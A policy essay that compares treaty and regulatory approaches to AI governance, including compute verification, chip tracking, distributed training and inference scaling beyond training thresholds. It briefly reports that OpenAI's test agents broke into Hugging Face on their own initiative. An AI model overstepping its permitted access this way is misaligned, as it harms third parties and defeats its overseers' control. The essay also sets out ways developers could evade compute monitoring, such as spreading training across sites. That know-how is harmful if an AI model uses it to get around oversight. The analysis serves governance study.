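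This history suggests that a treaty on the use of AI could take a decade and end up voluntary, but it does little to support a training-only treaty. The article concludes that the main adversaries must take part and that a consensus-based process cannot keep pace with AI, and both lessons also apply to a limit on training. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected any centralised international control of AI, and he did not make an exception for training.

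The reply about delay is therefore strongest against a treaty that tries to govern hospitals and newspapers. It is weaker against one that adds only tests and incident reports, which the United States and China have at least agreed to discuss. But even incident reports need a common definition of an incident, and none exists for AI. The Tribune contrasts the new American and Chinese channel with the hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like.

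### Certified national regulators

An international body could also check governments instead of individual companies or AI projects. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea, which it calls jurisdictional certification, and proposes a new International AI Organization to certify states.

1. States set up the organisation and agree on minimum standards for how a government must oversee civilian AI.
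2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a national regulator the power to enforce them, for example by licensing developers and making them liable for harm.
3. The organisation examines the state's laws and its regulator, and certifies the state if both meet the standards.
4. Certified states prohibit imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
5. Certified states can also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.
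6. The organisation can make these import and export rules a condition of certification.

The last step puts pressure on states that would prefer to stay neutral. Suppose country A has a certificate and country B does not. A company in B trains a model without supervision and builds it into accounting software. Country A, like every other certified state, must refuse the software and must not sell B any of the advanced chips it needs to improve its AI products. If A keeps trading with B, it can lose its own certificate, and other certified states would then have to stop buying A's AI products as well.

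Trager and colleagues took parts of this design from existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state supervises aviation, while national authorities decide which foreign airlines may land. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks more careful about dealing with them. The Task Force was set up without a treaty, and a group of willing states could likewise start certifying each other before the United States and China had agreed to anything.

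Certification also deals with the objection that states want different rules for deployment. The standards would set a minimum, and above it each government could decide what to permit in a hospital or a newsroom. The standards could cover training, deployment or both, and the organisation could change the balance as the technology changed, whereas a training-only treaty fixes that choice in its text.

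The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a military laboratory in a certified state could train a model of any size. This exemption may make it easier for governments to join, but it leaves out some of the systems that most worry other governments.

A proposal in Lawfare is similar to Trager and colleagues' scheme but would also offer poorer countries new benefits, rather than relying mainly on the fear of losing trade. Each member would regulate frontier development and deployment at home. Members would share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little, and would use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The United States and its allies could enforce the agreement by denying chips and data centres to states that do not comply, much as control over enriched uranium supports the rules on atomic energy.

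### Belfield's version

Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, is more specific about the national rules. In *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025), he starts with national laws tied to computing power. Developers of the largest models would assess the risks and seek approval in advance. Data centres would report how their customers used them, and further rules, the "release gate", would apply before a model reached the public.

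An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes, as the IAEA does for nuclear safeguards. A Secure Chips Agreement would prevent states without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. Belfield compares this agreement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (the NPT of his title). He also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs themselves. A state could support either this project or the system of regulation without the other.

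Belfield agrees with Trager and colleagues that governments should supervise companies and an international body should supervise governments. They differ mainly in the penalty. Trager and colleagues would restrict trade in both chips and products that contain AI, while Belfield's agreement concentrates on chips. His penalty is easier to apply, because a customs officer can recognise a shipment of processors but cannot tell whether an AI model wrote part of an accounting program. But it would have less effect on a country that already had enough chips or could make its own.

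Belfield's plan also has much in common with a training-only treaty. It relies on advance approval and data-centre reports, which a treaty on training would also need, and its release gate adds a single check at the start of deployment. The main difference is that a national official would decide whether a training run could go ahead, whereas under the MIRI draft, for example, foreign inspectors would also have to approve it.

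Supporters of a training-only treaty object to relying on certified national regulators. Certification covers a regulator's powers and procedures, so it does not show that a particular model is safe. A government that hopes to win an AI race has a reason to approve its own company's training run, and the international body might not learn of this until the next review. A fixed limit on training leaves less to the regulator's judgement, and inspectors can check compliance at the data centre.

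The threat of losing a certificate may also fail against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, so denying them to the United States would make little sense. Dutch and Taiwanese companies control other parts of the supply chain, but their governments depend on American protection or trade and would hesitate to use that power. China is building its own chip industry. Its companies also publish the weights of many models, and an import ban could hardly stop people from downloading them. According to The Indian Express, these models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America.

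A training-only treaty has the same difficulty with powerful states. No outside body could force the United States or China to accept a limit on training, so both would have to want it. Certification could at least begin without them. The objection about biased regulators is harder to answer, but it would be weaker if the international body could visit data centres itself as well as read the regulator's reports.

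### Rules on use alone

The title of a February 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, an engineers' magazine, sums up the remaining position: *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. On this view, a government should leave the training of models alone and write rules for anyone who uses AI in activities such as lending, medicine or policing.

The argument for regulating use alone is that the same model weights can help a chemist find a medicine or a criminal write a fraudulent letter. A rule on the weights restricts both people or neither, while a rule on use restricts only the criminal. A rule on use also still applies when the technology changes, since fraud is illegal whether the fraudster used a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, one trained with 10^26 FLOP, or no model at all. Once a model's weights are public, a government can no longer control the model, but it can still prosecute people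 who misuse it.

Rules on use alone work quite well for hospitals, employers and news sites that use AI. Each is easy to find, answers to an existing regulator and can be made to pay for mistakes. Nobody has to decide in advance which training runs are dangerous, and a small company can build a model without asking permission.

Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, has long argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. In 2024 it campaigned against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The firm invests in AI developers, including the French company Mistral AI, so it would lose money if rules on development raised those companies' costs or delayed their products. Someone without a stake in the result needs to check its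 estimate of the damage such rules would do.

Others distrust treaties without sharing this position on domestic law. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that the key to global AI safety is "continued American leadership in AI innovation". It says that AI innovation, with few exceptions, comes from or depends on American industry, science, infrastructure and capital. If so, American law already reaches most of the companies that matter, and a treaty would mainly slow them down. But this argument holds only if the United States regulates those companies well by itself, and it is unlikely to persuade a government that does not trust Washington to do so.

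Civil-rights campaigners have their own reasons for preferring existing law. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, welcomed the September appeal's effort to avert dangers to society, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. But he said politicians were overlooking that they were losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could meanwhile carry on as before. He argued that the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. He thinks the prospect of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

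Spielkamp does not want rules on use alone, because he would hold developers responsible. His objection about time still helps the use-only camp, since an existing law protects people during the years diplomats spend negotiating, whatever the treaty eventually covers.

### When a rule on use comes too late

Supporters of a training-only treaty accept that national law can punish fraud or discrimination, but they doubt that it can prevent a catastrophe, because most rules on use are enforced only after someone has broken them. The threat of punishment also weakens when the possible damage exceeds everything the wrongdoer owns.

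Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, and its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But a court can take no more than the $10 billion the company owns, so the company's expected loss is only $100 million. Its owners would have a financial reason to spend up to $100 million to remove the danger, although removing it would be worth $10 billion to everyone else. Insurance or criminal penalties could narrow this gap, but they could not close it for a harm that left no court to hear the case, which is the harm that worries supporters of the MIRI draft.

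AI can also cause harm that no user intended. While OpenAI was testing its agents, they broke into Hugging Face without any customer asking them to. Laws against computer attacks commonly require prosecutors to prove intent or knowledge, so a developer might escape criminal charges if its agents attacked someone on their own initiative, even if the victim could still sue it for negligence. Lawmakers could fill this gap by making companies responsible for whatever their agents do. But that rule would apply to developers during testing, which goes well beyond regulating use.

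Supporters of use-only rules can reply that a limit on training would also fail in some of these cases, because it cannot undo models that already exist, and a thief or a foreign intelligence service may ignore both kinds of rule. The reply is fair, but it does not apply to models that nobody has trained yet. Anyone who relies on use rules for those models has to believe that no single use could do irreparable damage.

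### Regulating the company

Dean W. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) that rules on use can be as burdensome as rules on models, and sometimes more so. A rule on models applies to the few companies that develop them, while a rule on use can apply to every employer, school and clinic that adopts the technology, most of which have no staff who understand it.

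Suppose a law on hiring software costs each of 100,000 employers $5,000 a year in audits and legal advice, or $500 million in total. Some employers might also give up a useful tool to avoid the paperwork. A law that cost each of ten developers $10 million a year would total $100 million and require no paperwork from employers, though developers could pass their costs on to customers. These figures are invented, but they show why the number of people under a rule matters as much as its strictness.

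Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, and they too oppose regulating models by training compute. The law could, for instance, apply to a company once it spent more than a set amount on AI research and development, whatever the size of its latest training run. A regulator would then examine how the company manages risk as a whole, much as a bank supervisor examines a bank's reserves and controls without approving each loan.

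This approach avoids several problems with drawing a line between training and deployment. A company could not escape the rules by moving work from pre-training into reinforcement learning, because the spending would still count. The rules could cover internal deployment and testing as easily as public release. They would not apply to a university that trained one fairly large model or a start-up that adapted someone else's.

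California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 combines the two approaches. It defines a frontier developer by a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, also had annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from the internal use of their models.

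A spending threshold also has weaknesses. A company with a cheaper method could build a dangerous model while spending less than the threshold. The same research budget buys more engineers in some countries than in others, so governments might struggle to agree on one figure. Military laboratories do not publish accounts. Once a company has released a model's weights, its regulator has no authority over the people who download them.

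Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote about regulation rather than a treaty, but a treaty could include their idea. States could agree to supervise every large developer on their territory, and an international body could certify their regulators, as Trager and colleagues propose. A supporter of a training-only treaty would answer that each government would still be supervising the company it wants to win the AI race. That government might tolerate a risk that its neighbours would not, which is the reason for having an international limit.

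### Where the positions disagree

The positions depend on different answers to four factual questions. The first two are how well outsiders can observe training and deployment, and how much of a model's ability comes from the large training run rather than from what people add afterwards. The other two are at what stage serious harm occurs, and whether national law can contain harm that starts in another country.

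The table lists what a person must believe to prefer each position to the others. A person can support international limits on training without holding every belief in the first row. For example, someone who thinks national law will fail to contain the harms of deployment can still want a treaty that limits training, but has no reason to restrict the treaty to training.

| Position | What outsiders can observe | Where capability comes from | When serious harm occurs | What national law can do |
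|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-only treaty | Inspectors can find and measure large training runs, but cannot check deployment nearly as well | Mostly from large training runs, including post-training | The worst harm becomes hard to stop once a dangerous model exists | It can handle the harms that remain once training is under control |
| Full-lifecycle treaty | Inspectors and auditors can also check testing, release and incidents | Scaffolds, extra inference and later changes add a significant part | Much of it occurs during testing, internal use or public use | It cannot contain harm from abroad without shared rules |
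| Certified national regulators | National regulators can observe both stages, and an international body can recognise a weak regulator | It may come from either stage, so standards must be easy to revise | A competent regulator can act in time at either stage | It is enough if states meet a common minimum and lose trade when they do not |
| Rules on use alone | Authorities can detect harmful uses and identify the people responsible | Its source matters less than what people do with it | It occurs in use, and courts can deter or repair it | It reaches the people responsible, or their own governments will |
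| Regulation of large developers | Regulators can examine a company's spending, security and internal use | It requires heavy spending, at whatever stage | Developers can prevent most of it, before or after release | The developer's home state will supervise it strictly, even during a race |

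## Is training easier to observe than deployment?

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 such chips for 100 days, while a run of 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, needs about 290.

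The table also estimates the electricity, assuming that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the servers and cooling.

| Size of run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |

Forty megawatts would supply about 30,000 American homes, and a site that draws that much power has substations and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite photographs. The 290 chips for the 10^24 FLOP run would fit into 37 servers in one room. Training at 10^26 FLOP is therefore concentrated, but many universities and medium-sized companies could own the hardware for 10^24. A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. With 2,900 chips, the largest run in the table would take 1,000 days.

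Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The example model, with 100 billion parameters, occupies 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so three chips can hold the weights, and a server with four or eight has memory to spare for running the model. Training the same model in 100 days takes about 2,900 chips, roughly a thousand times the three needed to hold the weights.

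A popular service generating a billion 1,000-token answers a day would need 2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to occupy about 5,800 chips at 40% utilisation, or 23,000 at 10%. An outsider could spot the data centres behind such a service as easily as those used for a large training run, but would have little chance of noticing a single copy of a model running in an office.

### Counting chips and checking their work

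Inspectors would have to find out where the chips are and what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends locating the chips by tracking them from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make them and several smaller sites might work together on one training run. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared building and install cameras to check that none left. They could begin immediately if the host government let them in.

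Chips could also report their own location. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within five milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so this method needs better protection against tampering than chips are likely to have now.

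It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same rack can train a model or run one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling computing hardware. Electricity is among the easiest things to measure. Training the language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average. A long, steady draw suggests a large computation, but climate simulations and financial models can look similar to AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would produce false alarms.

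Software can combine power readings with network traffic and chip activity to classify a workload. Ansari reports that such classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who disguise their work. Even if no one cheats, a classifier with 95% accuracy raises many false alarms when training is rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs in a year and 100 of them are training runs. If the classifier is right 95% of the time about each kind, it flags 95 of the 100 training runs and 495 of the other 9,900 jobs, so only about one flagged job in six is a training run.

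Inspectors can therefore use classification to decide where to look, but they would need better evidence to make an accusation. One source is compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of every job and inspectors check that the chip-hours they have not verified are too few for a prohibited run. Over 100 days, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 24 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 95% of them, the remaining 1.2 million would be enough for a run of about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That could hide a violation of a 10^24 FLOP limit, but not of a 10^26 FLOP limit.

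Inspectors also have to check that the register is accurate. They could repeat part of a declared job on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design of this kind. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training data, settings and intermediate versions, and inspectors would check that retraining from this record reproduces the snapshots. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock.

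Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. If 290 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre had been used in a prohibited run, a sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the same 290 were scattered through a national stock of a million, inspectors would need to examine about 10,300 chips for the same chance. If the run had used 29,000 of the million, a sample of about 100 would again be enough. These figures assume that the chips' logs are accurate, and Shavit notes that many chips already sold lack the security features needed to guarantee this.

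### How soon states could verify a treaty

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation, whether for training or deployment, but could do so after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special-purpose checking devices in data centres and build a separate facility, inspected and trusted by both sides, where software could test one side's records without revealing them to the other. The main exception is mobile equipment such as AI-enabled weapons, for which the prospects for verification remain limited even after five years.

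*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. The paper's main idea is redundancy. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

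| Study | Available with little preparation | Needs further development |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Checks on projects in which states pool resources | Rules on data-centre training and deployment: five years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | The three technical layers: no date given |
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections and chip counts | Most other methods: years of research |
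| Ansari's hardware study | Cloud companies' billing records; rough power monitoring | Meters built into chips: 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread |

Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one checking device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, which would be quicker than waiting for chips with built-in meters. H100s already have counters for their own operations, but Ansari points out that they were designed for debugging, not to withstand a hostile owner. European, American and British rules have all relied on developers to report their own training compute, so no government has yet shown that it can check those figures independently.

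Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic technical assumptions. They assume that training across many sites works almost as well as training at one, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. Their political assumption is more optimistic, since the five years begin only when governments commit to the effort. Scher and Thiergart also assume substantial political will.

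Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months. This easily covers a 10^26 FLOP training run, but not a 10^24 FLOP run on 290 chips. Their RAND working paper had not gone through formal peer review, and it draws on existing literature, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. Aaron Scher worked on both the MIRI report and the one by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage contributed to the Harack report and the RAND paper. Because of this overlap, the agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would provide, particularly as many of the technologies do not yet exist.

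None of the three concludes that states could verify training in data centres but not deployment there. Baker and colleagues consider much of the problem the same for both, because inspectors must establish which models, data and code the chips used. But enforcing a rule on every use of a model requires more complete knowledge than enforcing a limit on training, because inspectors must know about every copy of the model rather than rule out a few large runs. Scher and Thiergart call knowing about every copy a difficult task, and the solution they find most promising is to keep the weights from leaving a closely watched data centre.

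### Whether inspectors would see inference anyway

The MIRI draft would send inspectors even to data centres that claim to do only inference, because the same chips could train a model in secret. During training, chips exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For the example model, a set of corrections takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per correction, whereas a 1,000-token answer takes about 5 kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections into and out of a group of, say, 128 chips so that text can pass easily but corrections cannot. Inspectors could check the equipment without access to the code or to anyone's conversations.

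This method depends on training needing more communication than inference, a difference that may shrink as researchers keep finding ways to train with less. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction, because a model's attempts at tasks during training are inference. A treaty would have to specify whether a group of chips that only produces those attempts is training a model.

Checks can reveal secrets even if they never access customers' data. An article in War on the Rocks, a security-policy publication, points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A foreign monitor could use chip counts, connections and utilisation to learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Better analytical software would help monitors catch cheats, but it would also let them extract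 more secrets from the same data, including data collected years earlier.

The article proposes monitoring in which the inspected state can confirm exactly what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but presents it as conjecture that this would work for advanced computing against a hostile government. If it did not work, a training-only treaty would expose almost as much about a country's hardware as a wider treaty. The training-only treaty would still expose less about what people ask their models, because enforcing a rule against, for example, using AI for cyberattacks would require a person or a trusted filter to examine requests and answers.

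### Training spread across many sites

The calculation of 29,000 chips doesn't depend on where they are. Developers prefer to put chips in one place, where fast connections link them, but one trying to avoid inspectors might accept slower training across many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a simulation to estimate the hardware cost of such a run.

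| Size of distributed run | Estimated hardware cost |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion |

The estimates allow a run to last up to two years. The two smaller runs therefore need fewer chips than they would in 100 days, but the largest needs about 75,000, more than twice the earlier figure of 29,000, because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. A low threshold is again much harder to protect, because a small company could afford the smallest run, while only the largest companies and governments could afford the largest. Rahman also estimates that a distributed run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at one site.

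Rahman extrapolates these numbers from much smaller experiments. The largest published run of the kind Rahman simulates used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the lowest threshold in the table. Rahman is fairly confident that distributed training could exceed the thresholds in existing laws and proposals, but much less certain about the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and will risk discovery for as long as two years.

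Rahman still supports monitoring training. Frontier-scale data centres are too large to hide, and a secret alternative would still need chips, money and staff. Rahman recommends chip registers, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work, and concludes that together they would make secret training runs detectable again. This conclusion is a judgement about institutions, not a result of the simulation, which estimates costs and efficiency.

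MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a change to the institute's draft treaty that would count chips' memory as well as their speed in the rule on registering clusters. MIRI expects the change to nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale training run and to require five times as many sites, with more technicians who might report it. But companies also need memory to run large models, so closing this gap in the control of training would bring more machines used for inference under inspection and make the treaty intrude further on deployment.

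### What companies can already observe in deployment

Cloud companies and model developers already observe a great deal of deployment. They meter each request, identify the account that sent it, limit how much a customer can use, filter outputs and suspend accounts. They do this to bill customers and prevent abuse, but a regulator could use many of the same systems.

Ansari's September preprint, *Beyond Training*, examines 20 mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that information about it is true, and seven let someone intervene. Using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business, Ansari finds that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use. Two need more engineering, two need research, and one, measuring the energy used for each answer, is speculative.

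"In production" means only that a company sells or uses the underlying technology, so an outsider may still be unable to trust the result. For instance, companies publish results of tests on their own models, but a government cannot confirm from these reports alone that a company tested the same model it later sold.

Ansari therefore also rates each mechanism against four kinds of adversary (the developer, the deployer, the user and someone who fine-tunes the model), each with low, medium or high capability. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, though three are partly effective.

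A state can run the model on its own computers, where it controls the meters and filters and can switch them off. The three partial exceptions are trusted hardware that certifies what it runs, cryptographic signatures on an AI agent's use of tools, and limits on the number of requests. The last is doubtful because a state that uses its own chips for its own agencies doesn't need a commercial platform, though Ansari argues that even a state must use one to reach commercial scale.

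Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, but a filter or account limit on a provider's platform may still work afterward. Methods that check which model is running work better against fine-tuning, because they may reveal that someone has changed the model.

These are mostly one person's ratings. A second person re-rated the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two. The usual measure of agreement is 0.74 if small differences count less than large ones and 0.53 if all differences count equally, but neither number is precise with only seven cases. The second person did not re-rate the mechanisms against different adversaries, and the finding about states depends on those ratings.

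The two preprints can be compared because Ansari used the same readiness scale in both. In the hardware study, Ansari concludes that the tools a training treaty most needs, such as tamper-resistant meters and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are also the least mature. It would therefore be unfair to compare training inspections as they might work in five years with today's deployment controls. Regulators could observe much of both stages now if the company cooperated. Neither stage is easy to verify if a government is determined to cheat, but training at 10^26 FLOP at least requires an enormous amount of hardware.

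Observation also raises legal problems that readiness ratings don't measure. Records of inference may contain what patients told a hospital's model or what a reporter asked about a source, whereas a record of a training run concerns one company's project. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and finds the law on it underdeveloped. Metering usage is less intrusive than reading requests, but it provides less information about harm.

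### Data centres and private machines

Ansari's ratings cover models that commercial providers serve from their own or rented data centres, but not models that people download and run on private hardware, where no company meters requests or can suspend an account. A treaty that required every cloud provider to report misuse would produce no reports about models run this way.

Shavit had this kind of deployment in mind in 2023 when he restricted his proposal to training. Since copied weights can run on consumer chips, enforcing rules on every use would mean policing people's own computers, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He does not deny that society needs laws against harmful use, but he thinks controlling hardware is the wrong way to enforce them.

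The argument that training is easier to observe than deployment is persuasive for deployment on private machines, but much less so for deployment in large data centres. It compares the most visible form of training with the least visible form of deployment. A company that serves millions of people needs thousands of chips, staff, electricity contracts and a way to collect payment. If inspectors can count the chips used for a training run, they can also count the chips used to serve customers.

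Private hardware makes deployment harder to observe mainly when a model's weights are public. If a developer keeps the weights secret, nearly all use passes through its own or its partners' systems, and a regulator can obtain records from them. Once the developer publishes the weights, the regulator has no such records for copies run on private hardware. A treaty on training could stop a developer from producing such a model, while a treaty on deployment could require safeguards before its release.

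### The 1963 test ban and the limits of what can be seen

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have had to visit the site, where they could also have spied. In early 1963, according to War on the Rocks, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, including how inspections would work, and never agreed on a complete ban.

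Neither number came from a technical calculation of how many inspections would be enough. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 doubtful tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspecting three of them at random would give a 6% chance of finding the test, and inspecting seven would give 14%. Better instruments or intelligence could improve the odds, but each government still had to decide how much doubt it would tolerate.

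The treaty they signed later that year banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and left out underground tests. The two governments reached agreement without inspectors, and radioactive fallout from testing declined. But both countries went on developing weapons through underground tests for decades. States did not adopt a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and that treaty has never entered into force.

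Supporters of a training-only treaty could reasonably take encouragement from the partial nuclear test ban. A partial ban can remove one serious danger while diplomats still disagree about the rest, and large training runs may be the most serious danger AI poses. But a partial ban also encourages people to move their work to whatever it leaves out. The test ban allowed underground tests, which remained useful for designing weapons. Developers could similarly get around a limit on large training runs with smaller runs and heavier use of inference, and the treaty's value would depend on how much they could achieve that way.

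The 1963 test ban is a less favourable precedent for a training-only treaty in another respect. Each side could detect most of the banned tests from outside the other's territory. A satellite can show that a country has built a large data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or answering questions. To find out, inspectors would need the access to buildings and records that the test ban avoided. A treaty that strictly followed the 1963 approach would limit what outsiders can count, such as chips and large data centres, and so would restrict both training and deployment.

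## How much capability is added after training

A limit on large training runs restrains developers only if the size of a run predicts what the finished model can do. For several years it did so fairly well, because models improved in a regular way as developers trained them with more computation and data. A training-only treaty depends on the assumption that a model trained below the limit is too weak to cause a catastrophe and will remain so after inspections end.

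People can make a model more capable after its large training run by spending more inference on each task, by building a better scaffold around it, or by training it further. Ansari cites Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, who list four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. Developers can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, enlarge a trained model, or use unusually large amounts of inference, which is the only one of the four that requires no further training.

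### Ord's rule of thumb

A model uses more inference on a question when it writes out a longer chain of reasoning before answering, or when it produces many answers and a program picks the best. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gives a rule of thumb for the effect in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

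The inference term measures the increase over the normal amount of inference. A model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP starts at 24. Using 10,000 times the normal inference, or four orders of magnitude more, adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, for a total of 26.8. The model would then perform like one pre-trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The MIRI draft would permit this model, although it would perform like one trained with about 600 times the draft's upper limit.

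Earlier research suggested that a tenfold increase in inference often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of extra pre-training, and Ord's figure of 0.7 lies within that range. The choice of figure matters a great deal over several orders of magnitude. The table shows how much more inference a 10^24 FLOP model would need to match larger ones.

| Model to match | If the factor is 1 | If it is 0.7 | If it is 0.5 |
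|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 times | 19,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Ord warns that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more inference does not help. A model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase, and getting past the plateau takes considerable research. But he also observes that developers were making fast progress. OpenAI's o3 model used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

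Ord first wrote that inference threatened to break the whole approach of training thresholds. In his revision, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he says only that inference complicates these thresholds. He expects that the most capable systems will still need a lot of computation, because models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference.

The computing power required also limits what a small model can do this way. Training the example model with 100 billion parameters on a tenth of the data would take 10^24 FLOP. With 10,000 times the normal inference, a 1,000-token answer would take one H100 chip about 80 minutes at 40% utilisation. A small group could easily afford this for a few important questions, but a service that gave a billion such answers a day would need about 58 million chips.

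Extra inference can therefore raise a small model to a higher level for a few tasks, but is unlikely to do so for everything its users ask. Ord infers that stolen weights would be worth less to a thief who wanted to run the model at scale. But a thief who wanted only a few good answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons, could choose from more models.

### Measurements from 2026

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's argument on public benchmark results during a fellowship at MIRI. The study grouped models by estimated training compute, averaged the ten best scores at each level of inference, and estimated how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP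 needed 1.6 million.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. That would make the factor in Ord's formula 0.71, almost exactly the value Ord uses. But 1.6 million tokens is only 14 times 111,300, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which gives a factor of 0.86. The smaller model also needs less computation per token. If developers increase training compute tenfold in the standard way, the model has about three times as many parameters, so generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would take less than five times the computation. On this benchmark, inference may replace training more easily than Ord assumed.

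However, the comparison covers only one order of magnitude of training, and Ord's example requires a jump of almost three orders. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models released in each half-year studied, and models with more training scored higher at any given level of inference. Both findings make the full jump to 10^27 less likely. But on most of the benchmarks, newer models could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising.

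The study has little data and relies on estimates of training compute for most closed models. It also leaves out repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a program keeps the best. That method would suit someone who has many chips and needs to answer one important question.

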